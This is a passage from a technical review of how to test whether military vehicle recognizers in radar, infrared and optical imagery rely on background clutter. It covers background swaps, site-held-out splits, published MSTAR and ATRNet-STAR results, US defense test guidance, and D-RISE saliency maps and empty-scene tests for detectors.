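| ResNet18 | 73.4 | 68.0 | 56.7 | 1.1 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 85.9 | 41.5 | 72.7 | 4.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 83.8 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 3.7 |

The last column is for networks that the team trained further on vehicles with black or noisy surroundings. This training included no swaps with real ground, yet the networks lost less than 5 points on such swaps. The Shapley share of their score due to clutter also fell, by 25 points on average. Both measures indicate that the further training reduced the use of clutter. Some of the improvement may come from the networks getting used to cut-out vehicles, and we can't tell how much without a same-type control.

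The same is true of the 48 to 73 points lost before the new training. The replacement backgrounds came from scenes that belong to no vehicle type, so these losses combine the effects of cutting out the target, removing a familiar clue and adding unfamiliar ground.

Brightness may explain most of the loss from swapping backgrounds. When Peng and colleagues left the original ground in place and made it 3 dB brighter, the six networks lost 55 points on average, compared with 60 for the swap. One way to separate brightness from texture is to run the swap twice, once with the new ground unchanged and once with it scaled to the average brightness of the old ground. If the second version causes few errors, the networks were mainly using brightness.

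Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran a similar background swap in *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, and accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 percent. Training on chips with swapped backgrounds raised it above 90 percent, even though the backgrounds in the test chips came from a separate pool. With two swapped versions of each training chip, the networks did about as well as in the ordinary test.

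But the new ground was very different from an MSTAR field. The team took it from 175 chips, chosen from a set of 1,159 without vehicles. Only 120 chips in that set show open natural ground such as grass, and most contain trees, buildings, roads or streams. The team doesn't say how many of each kind it used. A tank from a flat field could therefore end up beside a building, whose strong echoes might confuse even a network that had never used the grass as a clue. Putting the target on grass from another vehicle type's chips would better test whether the network uses the background as a shortcut.

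Geng and colleagues also changed the brightness without pasting anything. They trained a network on the public JPEG versions of MSTAR images, in which some vehicle types have visibly brighter ground, and it scored 97.2 percent. The same network scored 65.3 percent on images they made from the raw data with balanced contrast. A network trained and tested on balanced images scored 88.5 percent. This suggests the first network used the brightness of the ground, although balancing the contrast also changes the vehicle's pixels.

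Swapping the background can cause errors even in a recognizer that never receives the background. Peng and colleagues tested a ResNet18 whose input was only the vehicle, cut out by an automatic program. It lost 40.9 points when they replaced the background clutter. With fixed outlines, it lost nothing, because the new background didn't affect the cut-out. The program must therefore have drawn worse outlines on the new background. In a complete recognition system, an error after a swap may come from a step before the network.

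### Two MSTAR studies without swaps

Two other studies are relevant, although neither pastes vehicles onto new ground. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) adds a training term meant to reduce a network's use of the background. With it, VGG16's accuracy on the standard MSTAR test rose from 92.8 to 98.6 percent. But the test images show the same ground as the training images, so a network could also improve by using the ground more. Testing VGG16 on swapped backgrounds, trained with and without the term, would show whether its use of the background rose or fell.

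Dong and colleagues also found that accuracy was highest when only the central 40 by 40 pixels were visible and fell as they revealed more of the chip. They conclude that the background interferes with learning about the vehicle. But a dependable clue would not normally lower accuracy, and Shaya's ConvNeXt did slightly better on whole chips than on the vehicle's square alone. Dong's scores may have fallen only because VGG16 and ResNet18 trained less well on the larger images, since the team didn't add shifted or altered copies to the training set.

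Li and colleagues tested HDANet, a network designed to suppress clutter, on real images of vehicles in new scenes, without swapping backgrounds. They used three vehicle types that appear on more than one grassland in MSTAR, training on one grassland and testing on two others. Because the vehicles stood on the new ground, the images have no faults from cutting out the vehicles. A-ConvNet scored 69.1 percent and HDANet 94.8 percent.

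Li and colleagues also ran A-ConvNet with a mask that removed the clutter and shadow. The mask lowered accuracy from 98.1 to 94.9 percent on the standard ten-type test but raised it from 69.1 to 85.3 percent on the new grasslands. These results suggest that the ground helped A-ConvNet recognize targets at the old site and caused some of its errors at the new ones.

### Why a pasted radar image is not a real one

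A target carefully pasted onto another background can look almost natural in a photograph. This is harder to achieve in a radar image because the vehicle and the ground both contribute to the same pixels.

Radar echoes add up as waves. If part of a vehicle alone would give a pixel a magnitude of 3 and the ground alone would give 1, together they give anything from 2 to 4, depending on how the waves line up. Pasting the vehicle onto a new background keeps the old sum, although the new ground would have produced a different one. This error mostly affects the fainter parts of the vehicle, because the range for a strong reflector with a magnitude of 30 is only 29 to 31. Turning or resizing the cut-out also blends neighboring pixels, which smooths the radar image's natural grain.

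The shadow has to point away from the radar. In MSTAR chips it always lies above the vehicle, as Li and colleagues note, so a cut-out keeps the right shadow direction if it stays upright. Turning it by 180 degrees would point the shadow toward the radar, which is impossible. The shadow's length also has to fit the depression angle, and trees or buildings in the new scene need matching shadows. On a slope or among bushes, even a shadow with the right direction and length would have the wrong outline.

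Radar echoes that bounced between the vehicle and its original surroundings are the hardest part to correct, because some fall inside the vehicle's outline and are copied with it onto the new background. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) lists these interactions and shadowing among the ways the surroundings change a target's appearance.

Liu and colleagues show that in the real scenes of ATRNet-STAR, trees and buildings also block some of a vehicle's echoes or add their own on top of them. A pasted vehicle is always complete, so it may be easier to recognize in a city or a wood than a vehicle actually imaged there.

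Some of these faults make a network seem to rely on the background more than it does, while others hide its reliance:

| Fault | Effect on apparent reliance | Does same-type ground correct for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard edge or mismatched grain | Exaggerates | Yes, if equally visible on both kinds of ground |
| Vehicle echoes outside the outline cut off | Exaggerates | Mostly |
| Shadow left behind | Exaggerates | Mostly |
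| Remains of another vehicle in the new ground | Exaggerates | No |
| Rim of old ground around the vehicle | Hides | No |
| Old ground echoes inside the vehicle | Hides | No |
| New ground scaled to the old brightness | Hides use of brightness | No |

Echoes left in a background by its original vehicle are especially harmful. They favor the right answer when that vehicle was the same type as the pasted target, and the wrong answer when it was a different type. This widens the gap between the scores on same-type and different-type backgrounds, even if the network ignores the grass completely.

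The edge can also make the control unreliable. MSTAR's fields differ in brightness, so a vehicle's outline may stand out more on ground from another vehicle type's images than on ground from its own type's. This made almost no difference in Bersch and colleagues' photographs, but it should be checked separately in radar images. Testers could compare only swaps in which the old and new ground are about equally bright, although this also removes brightness as a clue.

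For most target types in MSTAR, the same-type ground is the ground around one particular vehicle, seen from many directions. Ground from a chip taken in nearly the same direction keeps every bush in place, while ground from the opposite direction has the same texture but a different layout. If a network does much better with the first kind, it has probably memorized the layout. A researcher who used only the second kind would attribute the resulting loss of accuracy to the cut and underestimate how much the network relies on the background.

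### Simulated and generated ground

A simulator can avoid many of these faults by calculating the echoes from the vehicle and the ground together. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes a fast radar simulator, Salsa, and varies the interactions between echoes to produce more diverse training images. A researcher could use the same approach to test a network by simulating one vehicle on two kinds of ground, keeping everything else the same and comparing the network's answers.

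This test would need a control too, because a network trained on real images may do badly on simulated ones. The comparison should therefore be between two simulated images. The simulated ground would also have to reproduce whatever the network relies on in the real field. If it relies on the position of a few bushes, a generic patch of grass won't reveal the shortcut.

Generative models could produce a new background without a visible seam around the target. *EarthSynth* (2025) combines objects with new backgrounds in ordinary satellite images to give other models more varied training data. For radar, Song and colleagues warn that such models learn what images look like, so the shadows and displaced echoes they generate may not fit the geometry of the scene.

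*GeoDiff-SAR II* (2026) deals with part of this problem by guiding the image generator with a 3D model of the target. On a set of real radar images with few viewing directions, adding the generated images raised the F1 score for recognizing the direction (a combined measure of missed and false answers) from 2.5 to 95.0 percent. This suggests the generated targets change correctly with the viewpoint, but the experiment didn't test whether their echoes change correctly with the ground.

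A generator trained on MSTAR could also learn the shortcut. If the researcher requests a T-62 on a BTR-70's field, the generator might draw the T-62's usual grass, because its training images show that tank only on that grass. The recognizer would then label the tank correctly, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it doesn't use the ground. To catch this, the researcher could blank out the vehicle in the generated image and give the rest to a network trained only on backgrounds. If that network outputs "T-62" instead of "BTR-70", the generator probably didn't change the ground as requested.

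## Does the recognizer still work at a site it has never seen?

Imaging real vehicles at a new site avoids the faults of pasted and generated backgrounds, because the vehicle, its shadow and the ground all belong to the same scene. It also comes closest to testing what a user of the software needs to know. But much more than the ground changes between sites, so although a drop in accuracy is easy to measure, its cause is hard to identify.

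### How to hold out a site

The split between training and test sites has to come before anyone adjusts the contrast, chooses settings or trains a network:

1. Group the images by place and collection day, and keep all images of one place on the same side of the split. The test site should also come from a different day if possible, because neighboring fields imaged on one day share the weather and the radar's calibration.
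2. Check that every vehicle type appears at every site.
3. Set one site aside for testing, and keep its images out of everything else, including any pretraining without labels.
4. Use a different site to decide when to stop training. Spare chips from the training sites would favor the version of the network that knows those sites best.
5. Train, test, and repeat with another site left out until each has had its turn. Report the score for every site, not only the average.

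If a vehicle type is missing from a site, the site becomes a clue to the type. A network trained without images of a T-62 at a particular site can learn to rule out the T-62 whenever it recognizes that ground. To isolate the effect of the place, the same physical vehicles should also appear at every site. Using different vehicles of the same type makes the test more realistic but adds another possible cause of errors.

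A random split can't replace this procedure. Suppose a radar images a vehicle from all sides and produces a chip every 1.2 degrees, as in MSTAR, and a random draw sends 70 percent of the chips to training. The chance that at least one of a test chip's two immediate neighbors is in the training set is

1 − 0.3² = 0.91

Six neighbors lie within 3.6 degrees on either side, which raises the chance to 99.9 percent. They show the same vehicle beside the same bushes from almost the same direction. Holding out a whole range of directions removes these near-duplicates, but the test chips still show the same field.

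MSTAR is poorly suited to holding out each site in turn for testing, because most of its public target types appear on only one patch of ground. In ATRNet-STAR, the city, factory and sandstone scenes each contain all 40 types, so researchers could hold out each of these three in turn. However, the dataset's official split fixes which scenes are for training and which are for testing.

### New scenes in ATRNet-STAR

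In that split, networks train on 19,584 chips from the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. They are then tested on 77,791 chips from the city, the factory and the woodland, where trees and buildings surround many of the vehicles. Liu and colleagues tried ten networks, with these accuracies in percent:

| Network | Random split | New scenes | Woodland alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 88.8 | 21.6 | 6.8 |
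| ResNet18 | 90.6 | 16.1 | 4.2 |
| ResNet34 | 91.7 | 18.0 | 5.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 96.0 | 16.5 | 4.2 |
| ViT | 76.4 | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| HiViT | 86.8 | 15.8 | 3.8 |
| SARATR-X | 96.4 | 19.5 | 2.7 |
| HDANet | 89.1 | 33.6 | 27.6 |
| MS-CVNet (uses phase) | 80.9 | 26.1 | 20.2 |
| LDSF (uses phase) | 88.2 | 29.7 | 26.3 |

The first eight networks use only the brightness of the radar image, and they score between 12.9 and 33.6 percent on the new scenes. The last two also use the phase of the radar waves. Scores on the random split are a poor guide to scores on the new scenes. ConvNeXt scores 7 points higher than VGG16, a much older design, on the random split but 5 points lower on the new scenes. HDANet, designed to suppress clutter, scores highest on the new scenes.

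The woodland scores are very low, but seven of them are probably on a different scale from the rest. Only 11 of the 40 types appear in the woodland, and these seven scores are consistent with an average over all 40 that counts the 29 absent types as zeros. Multiplying them by 40/11 gives 7 to 25 percent. This correction makes the scores for the separate scenes agree better with the published total for each of the seven networks. For most of these networks, the woodland may be about as hard as the city, although Liu and colleagues single it out as especially difficult.

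Shaya ran the background-only and target-only controls on the same split, with an 80-pixel square around the vehicle. The figures are percentages for ConvNeXt-Small, averaged over three training runs:

| Input | Training scenes | All new scenes | Factory | City | Woodland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 96.8 | 22.8 | 23.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 |
| Background only | 75.6 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
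| Target only | 94.7 | 30.8 | 32.5 | 30.2 | 23.9 |
| Mask position only | 6.9 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 9.0 |

At the new scenes, background-only accuracy fell to only 1.7 points above that of a network given the mask's position but no radar image, and in the woodland it was lower than that network's.

The mask-position score of 9.0 percent in the woodland is about what guessing would produce, so it is not evidence that placement reveals much there. The 11 types that appear on bare soil have 768 training chips each, and the other 29 have 384. A network with no useful information would tend to predict one of the 11 common types. The woodland contains only those 11, so such guesses would be right about one time in 11, or 9.1 percent.

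SARATR-X, the network pretrained on radar images, did no better in Shaya's test, scoring 16.8 percent on whole chips, 6.0 percent on the background alone and 26.1 percent on the target alone. Liu and colleagues found SARATR-X ahead of ConvNeXt at the new scenes, while Shaya found it 6 points behind, so which network does better depends on how they are trained. But in Shaya's runs both networks improved without the distant background, ConvNeXt by 8.0 points and SARATR-X by 9.3.

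### Where the 74 points went

ConvNeXt's accuracy on whole chips fell by 74 points between the training scenes and the new ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results to interference from the background, and Shaya writes that his controls measure this directly. They measure only a small part of it. The network that saw just the target area lost 63.9 points, so the extra loss that comes with the distant background is

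(96.8 − 22.8) − (94.7 − 30.8) = 74.0 − 63.9 = 10.1 points

About 2 of these points come from the background helping at the old scenes, and 8 from it hurting at the new ones. This split of the whole-chip network's errors is approximate because it comes from comparing two separately trained networks, and a network that never sees the distant ground may also learn more about the vehicle. Still, removing the background helped in all three scenes, which is good evidence that the background misled the network.

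The surroundings could have lowered accuracy without being a shortcut. A wall or a tree may produce bright echoes unlike anything on sandstone, and these could confuse a network that had never used the ground to identify a vehicle type. The contrast adjustment may also contribute. Shaya stretches each image according to its visible pixels, so a bright building in a whole chip can darken the vehicle. If the vehicle's brightness is 100 and the building sets the top of the scale at 250, the vehicle comes out at 0.4. In the target-only version, the building is often outside the square, and the vehicle may come out near 1. Stretching both versions according to the pixels in the square would show how much of the 8-point gain is due to contrast.

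One possible reason the target-only network lost 64 points is that its input still included some ground. The vehicle's bounding box typically fills only a third of the square, and the rest could mislead the network just as the distant ground did. Repeating the test with smaller squares would help check this. If accuracy rises at the new scenes as the square shrinks but holds steady at the old ones, the nearby ground is also reducing accuracy at new scenes.

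The vehicle's own echoes also change. Asphalt reflects them differently from sand, and trees and walls add more echoes. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey, lists occlusion, camouflage, and the radar's angle and resolution among the conditions that alter a target's echoes. A mask cannot undo these changes because they affect the vehicle's own pixels.

Occlusion removes some of a vehicle's echoes. Liu and colleagues could not label some targets because too little of them was visible, so the test set leaves out the most heavily hidden ones. Scoring fully visible and partly hidden vehicles separately would show how much of the loss in accuracy comes from occlusion.

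Gaps in the training scenes may also have lowered accuracy. Since only 11 types appear on bare soil, a network can learn that bare soil means one of those 11. Another of Shaya's experiments shows how strong this kind of effect can be. He trained networks on 30 types at depression angles of 15 and 60 degrees, and on the other 10 types only at 15 degrees. At 60 degrees, the networks' accuracy on the 10 types was 9.0 percent, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had training images at that angle. They labeled 89.5 percent of the chips showing those 10 types as one of the 30, apparently because they had learned that a steep view meant one of the 30.

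Something similar could happen in a factory yard that resembles bare soil. A researcher could test this by counting how often the network labels one of the other 29 types as one of the 11. A fair baseline is 43 percent, the 11 types' share of the training chips, because a network that guessed in proportion to its training data would name one of them that often.

Viewing direction is a less likely cause. The radar imaged each vehicle every 30 degrees in the training scenes and every 5 degrees in the city, so many city chips show a direction missing from training. But the factory images are also 30 degrees apart, and the network did only slightly better on them than on the city images.

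Finally, the starting figure of 96.8 percent is probably too high. Shaya measured it on a tenth of the chips from the training scenes, which he set aside while training on the rest. He also used those chips to choose the best version of each network. The sandstone scene has 384 chips of each type, which matches 12 directions, 4 depression angles, 4 polarizations and 2 radar bands. If he chose the tenth at random, nearly every chip in it had a twin in training that showed the same view in another polarization:

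1 − 0.1³ = 0.999

So the 74 points include the effect of losing these twins, which is unrelated to the new kind of ground. A better baseline would be the score at a familiar place on a day the recognizer has not seen. Liu and colleagues collected images at the factory several times, so their data might allow this test.

### Three scenes are three pieces of evidence

The 77,791 test chips come from three scenes, and they aren't independent because thousands of them share the same streets, trees and weather. The usual formula, which assumes independent trials, gives the score of 22.8 percent a margin of error of 0.3 points. That margin describes how well the score is known for these three scenes and doesn't cover how much it might differ at a fourth.

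A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much the sharing matters:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of chips, m is the number per site, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two chips from the same site. If the three sites had about 25,930 chips each and the correlation were only 0.01, the 77,791 chips would carry as much information about new sites as 299 independent ones. Collecting a million more chips at the same three sites would barely help, because the effective number cannot exceed 3/0.01 = 300. A fourth site would raise this limit to 400.

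Treating each scene as one observation gives a more honest margin. The gains from removing the distant background were 8.6 points at the factory, 8.0 in the city and 3.9 in the woodland. Their average is 6.8, with a standard deviation of 2.6. For three observations, the 95 percent interval is

6.8 ± 4.30 × 2.6/√3 ≈ 6.8 ± 6.4

so the average gain across similar places could be anywhere from less than 1 point to about 13. With ten sites and the same spread, the margin would shrink to 1.8 points. Even this calculation assumes that the scenes are a random sample of such places, whereas Liu's team picked them.

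Shaya's margin of 0.8 points for whole chips is the variation among three networks trained on the same two scenes and tested on the same three. It shows that the result doesn't depend on a lucky training run, but not that it would hold at other sites. The training data is just as limited, since 29 of the 40 types come from the sandstone scene alone. Rotating which scenes are used for training and testing would show whether only networks trained on open ground transfer poorly.

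### Two comparisons that change several things at once

*Military Ground Targets Database (MGTD) for SAR ATR* (Balleri, Aouf and colleagues, 2019) describes 1,728 radar images of scale-model tanks, with suggested training and test sets that have different backgrounds. The tanks are the same three types as in Belloni and colleagues' occlusion maps. Researchers at Cranfield University in Britain rotated the models on a turntable and varied the gun, the turret and the depression angle to make 24 sequences. The training and test sets also differ in depression angle, and the models are mostly in different configurations.

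This makes it hard for a network to succeed by memorizing the laboratory. A high score would therefore be good evidence that it recognizes the models. If the score were low, finding out which of the three changes caused the errors would take extra test sets that each change one thing. Liu and colleagues count two laboratory backgrounds, so the test covers only one new background. Few people can try it, because the university restricts access to the images.

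In a symposium paper, *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, Milligan (2026) reports that a network scored 93 percent on MSTAR and 41 percent on data derived from ATRNet-STAR. He attributes the drop to vehicles that are off center or rotated, so the result is probably less relevant to unseen sites than it first seems. He concludes that MSTAR is useful for developing recognizers but not for judging whether they are ready for use.

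The conclusion is reasonable, but the 41 percent is not a usable result for a held-out site. Milligan's results list ten military types, including the T-72 and the BMP-2, but the ATRNet-STAR dataset that Liu and colleagues released contains only civilian vehicles. He cites a 2020 US Air Force report for the dataset, so he may have used different images under the same name. He also writes that he tested the same trained network on both datasets, yet four of the ten types are absent from his MSTAR results. Even if the images did come from a new site, moving and rotating the vehicles could be enough to explain the drop, without any effect from the change of ground.

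### What official test guidance requires

US military rules control who sees the test data much more tightly than where the data comes from. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works under realistic conditions. It calls for an independent test set that has "no common instance" with the developers' data. Testers must withhold this set from the developers, and it must represent the conditions of use. It should include both familiar kinds of examples and new ones that differ from the training data.

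The definition doesn't mention places. A chip taken 1.2 degrees away from a training chip is a different instance, so a random split of MSTAR would meet the "no common instance" rule even though both sets show the same fields. The requirements for new examples and realistic conditions favor testing at new sites but don't make it mandatory. Test plans must also explain how the training and test data are related, for example in their origin. Listing the sites and collection days for each set would be a simple way to do this.

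A sound test needs images that are both secret and from a new site, because the two precautions protect against different problems. If developers can see the test images, they may adjust the network until it does well on them, even when the images come from a new place. The ATRNet-STAR scene split has this weakness, because anyone can download its test chips and try one design after another. A secret test set from the training site prevents such tuning, but the network can still rely on familiar ground.

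The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the common practice of setting aside 10 to 30 percent of the data for testing during development. It advises testers to check that the resulting sets are "statistically similar". A random split passes this check easily, but data from a new site will often fail it, and should, because the purpose of the test is to try the recognizer on unfamiliar ground.

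The guidebook warns against test data that are too similar to the training data, because the results then may not apply to conditions missing from the training data. It also warns that a test set can be so different that the system fails and testers learn little from the failure. The ATRNet-STAR scene split comes close to this, because ground, clutter and occlusion all change together. According to the guidebook, measures of similarity are still a research topic, and testers will mostly have to rely on experts to judge whether the data match the expected conditions of use.

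Testers could follow both pieces of advice for a vehicle recognizer by using two test sets. One would contain new images from the training sites, taken on another day, and would show whether the network had learned its task at all. The other would come from several withheld sites, starting with open ground similar to the training sites and moving on to streets and woods. Running the target-only control at each step would show when the surroundings begin to harm recognition.

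## How do the tests change for infrared and optical images, and for detectors?

The same tests can be run on infrared and optical images, but their backgrounds contain different clues from those in radar images. A bigger change is that the software usually has to find the vehicle in a large scene as well as name it.

### Heat as a clue

A thermal infrared camera records the heat that surfaces give off. A vehicle's brightness therefore depends on the weather, the time of day and whether its engine has been running. Around dawn and dusk, a parked vehicle can be as warm as the ground behind it and almost disappear.

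Hiding a hot vehicle also changes the scene's temperature range, so it matters whether the tester hides it before or after rescaling the image. Suppose the ground runs from 10 to 20 °C and the engine cover is at 60 °C. Rescaling the image so that its coldest pixel is 0 and its hottest is 1 puts the ground between 0 and 0.2. If the tester hides the vehicle before rescaling, the ground fills the whole range from 0 to 1, with five times its usual contrast. If the tester hides it afterwards, the ground looks normal, but its low contrast reveals that something hot was there.

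For test-time masking, it is better to hide the vehicle after the contrast stretch, so that only the hidden region changes. For a background-only control, it is better to hide the vehicle before the stretch, as with radar chips. A fixed temperature scale for all images works for both tests, unless the camera adjusts its own contrast while recording.

In *Background Invariant Classification on Infrared Imagery*, Arif, Yong and Mahalanobis (2022) used 116,640 simulated images of tanks, troop carriers and trucks. They subtracted the vehicle's average value from every pixel, which can put information about the vehicle into the ground pixels. If trucks were 10 units warmer than the ground and tanks 30, the ground would come out at −10 around every truck and −30 around every tank. They then removed backgrounds by setting them to zero, which after the subtraction is the vehicle's own average, so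 a removed background represents ground exactly as warm as the vehicle rather than black.

A small network scored 75.2 percent on backgrounds absent from training. A second version scored 91.7 percent after it was trained to bring its internal activations closer to those of a network trained on vehicles without backgrounds. This suggests the first version had learned the background. But the test images also showed the vehicles with new heat patterns, which could explain some of the first version's errors.

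Arif and colleagues also replaced the test backgrounds with random plain shades. The two versions then scored 70.4 and 88.1 percent, each only 4 or 5 points lower than before, probably because the original test backgrounds were already unfamiliar and offered few clues.

An infrared shortcut can also lie inside the vehicle's outline. If one vehicle type was always filmed with a warm engine and another with a cold one, a network could tell them apart by engine heat. It would score very well on a target-only control, so that control would not reveal the problem. Testing the network on images of the same vehicle with its engine warm and cold would reveal it.

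### Color, tracks and sunlight

Optical images add color, roads and wheel tracks. Tracks are a borderline case between target and background, because the vehicle made them and they may indicate its type. A road is more clearly background. *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling* (2025) describes testing whether a network still finds cars without a road by pasting the cars onto random backgrounds.

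Shadows depend on the position of the sun rather than the sensor. A vehicle 2.5 meters tall casts a 6.9-meter shadow when the sun is 20 degrees above the horizon and a 1.4-meter shadow when it is at 60 degrees. If a team photographed all its trucks in the morning and all its tanks at noon, a recognizer could tell them apart by the length of their shadows, regardless of the vehicles' shapes. A background swap therefore needs new ground photographed with the sun in the same position as in the original image.

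The choice of fill value still matters, especially for distant vehicles. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) found that blanking out the background disturbs a network far more when the object is small.

### From one label to a list of boxes

A classifier returns one label for a chip, while a detector takes a whole scene and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. The detector can miss a vehicle, put the box in the wrong place, give the wrong label, or report a vehicle where there is none. The background may affect one of these errors and not another. For example, a road could help a detector find a truck without helping it tell the truck from a bus.

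Testers therefore have to specify which output they are testing. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) points out that LIME and RISE, two methods designed for classifiers, can be adapted to detectors but mainly explain the label, not the location.

The controls for radar chips also need changes when testing detectors. A black square over the vehicle marks its location, so a detector trained on such images could learn to draw a box around every black square. The target-only control has a similar fault. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of detection in aerial images, warns that a detector trained on images with masked backgrounds may treat anything unmasked as an object. Its remedy is to add the original images to the training set.

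### D-RISE

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced D-RISE, which covers both label and location. It needs only the detector's inputs and outputs:

1. Choose a detection to explain, meaning a box and its label.
2. Make about 5,000 random masks. Each starts as a coarse grid, usually 16 by 16, in which every cell has an even chance of being visible. Enlarge it to the size of the image, with soft edges and a random shift.
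3. Apply each mask to the scene, run the detector, and collect all the boxes it proposes.
4. Score how closely each proposed box matches the original detection, and use the best score as the mask's weight.
5. Multiply each mask by its weight and add them all up.

The score in step 4 is

s = IoU × label similarity × objectness

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Label similarity compares the probabilities for each class, and objectness is the detector's estimate that the box contains any object at all. (Some detectors don't produce this estimate, and the formula then leaves it out.)

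Suppose the detector labels a tank "T-72". With some trees hidden, the best box might score 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.77. With the turret hidden, the box might stay in place while the label shifts toward "BMP-2", for a score of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.16. The product doesn't show which factor fell, so a tester who wants to know whether the ground affects the location or the label could save the three factors and make a map from each.

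Another example shows how to read the finished map. Suppose the weight is 0.6 when the vehicle and a nearby road are both visible, 0.3 when only the vehicle is visible, and 0 when the vehicle is hidden. If each fills one grid cell, 5,000 masks give these approximate totals:

| Cell | Total |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | 1,125 |
| Road | 750 |
| Field that the detector ignores | 563 |

The ignored field gets a large total because it is visible in half of the masks where the detection survives. The gap between 750 and 563 is the evidence that the detector uses the road.

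D-RISE can also explain a missed vehicle, because a person can draw the box in step 1 if the detector doesn't supply one. For a vehicle with the wrong label, the tester can make one map for the right label and one for the wrong label, then subtract one from the other. Petsiuk and colleagues used this method on a television mislabeled "microwave" and traced the error to the television's surroundings.

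They also planted a shortcut by putting a blue dot at the corner of every fire hydrant's box in the training images. When they moved the dot in test images, it could cause false alarms, and the maps highlighted it. But they show only a few examples and no maps from a network trained without dots for comparison.

D-RISE has trouble with distant vehicles. In an infrared frame of 640 by 512 pixels, each cell of its usual grid covers 40 by 32 pixels, which is enough to hold a small vehicle and the ground around it. Petsiuk and colleagues sometimes used a 30 by 30 grid, which would reduce each cell here to about 21 by 17 pixels, but finer grids need more masks. Even 5,000 masks took 70 seconds per image with YOLOv3, a fast detector.

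### Running the detector on empty scenes

The simplest background-only test for a detector is to give it scenes without vehicles. Unlike the control for classifiers, this tests the original network and requires no masks:

1. Collect empty scenes from the training sites, ideally including the exact places where vehicles stood, and have a person check that they are empty.
2. Run the trained detector with the confidence threshold that its users would set.
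3. Count the false alarms per image and the share of images with at least one. Record their labels and positions.
4. Repeat with empty scenes from sites that supplied no training images.

If the detector keeps reporting a "T-62" on the grass where the T-62 used to stand, it has learned to recognize the place. False alarms on rocks and sheds at every site more likely mean that it confuses those objects with vehicles.

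*Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) shows one way to count false alarms. In forest scenes with no people, the detector GLIP reported about 21 people per image at a threshold of 0.25, and at least one in every image. The study also separates false alarms on belongings, such as items lying on the forest floor, from those on bare background.

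Ordinary accuracy scores can hide this problem. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (2024) tested detectors on photographs containing none of the objects they were trained to find. It reports that background errors stay high even in better detectors, which make fewer errors of other kinds.

A detector may report a vehicle only when the surroundings are also familiar, so a low false-alarm count doesn't show that it ignores the ground. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) found this pattern in everyday photographs when they pasted single objects onto new backgrounds and ran five detectors. Missed objects rose by 90 to 227 percent, while false alarms fell by 33 to 61 percent. A test on empty scenes would have revealed little of this, so testers should also count the vehicles a detector misses on unusual ground.

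Pasting the objects in may have caused some of those misses. To check, Zlotnikov and colleagues ranked the backgrounds by how often each kind of object appears in that kind of scene. They then measured how often the detector proposed a box in the right place, at any confidence. This rate fell by 3.6 percent on backgrounds in the middle of the ranking and by 22.5 percent on those where the object appears least often. Both groups contain pasted objects, so pasting alone is unlikely to explain the difference. In unaltered photographs, the detectors also missed 29 to 66 percent more objects in unusual settings than in mid-ranked ones.

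### Military vehicles in infrared and optical video

The US Army's ATR dataset would suit these tests. According to *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023), it has 189 infrared and 97 visible-light videos of ten vehicle types, filmed from 1 to 5 kilometers away. Each video has 1,800 frames. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) says that only researchers in NATO countries can get the dataset. It also includes weather records and the targets' temperature differences, so a tester could check whether some vehicle types were filmed in different conditions from the others.

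Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* that the vehicles drive in circles in front of similar, unchanging backgrounds. Many earlier studies trained on every tenth frame and tested on the rest, so most test frames were within five frames of a training frame. Mital's team instead trained a YOLOv8 detector on front and rear views at night and tested it on side views. This removes the near-duplicate frames, but the background is still familiar to the detector.

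Adding 9,000 simulated images raised the detector's mean average precision from 90.0 to 94.6 percent. This measure combines how many vehicles a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right, meaning that they have the correct label and an IoU of at least 0.5. With these images, the detector also mistook the background for a vehicle less often, and the share of SHAP importance inside the vehicle's box rose from 39 to 54 percent.

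Mital and colleagues conclude that the simulated images made the detector focus more on the vehicles. But those images also supplied the side views missing from the real training set, so the detector may instead have become better at recognizing vehicles from the side. The 46 percent outside the box, like the clutter shares for radar, is not the share of answers that depend on the background. Counting false alarms separately on crops without vehicles would give more direct evidence.

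The maps were more useful for finding confusions between vehicles. The detector mistook the hot hood of an SUV for the hot exhaust of a BTR-70 in 57 cases. After the team made the simulated SUV's surface look more like the real SUV's, the number fell to 24.

In a newer study, the effect of the ground is hard to separate from other factors. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, took detectors trained on civilian images and tested them on 80 new videos that included T-72 tanks and other military vehicles. The best detector's average precision was close to 30 percent. All the aerial video came from one site in France and all the ground-level video from another in Norway, so a difference in results between the sites could come from the terrain, the camera's height or the size of the vehicles.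 The team also merged all vehicles into one class, so the study can't test whether the ground reveals a vehicle's type.

Neither study measures reliance on the background directly. Both datasets could support an empty-scene test if the teams filmed the same sites without vehicles.

### XAITK-Saliency and the Pentagon's test tools

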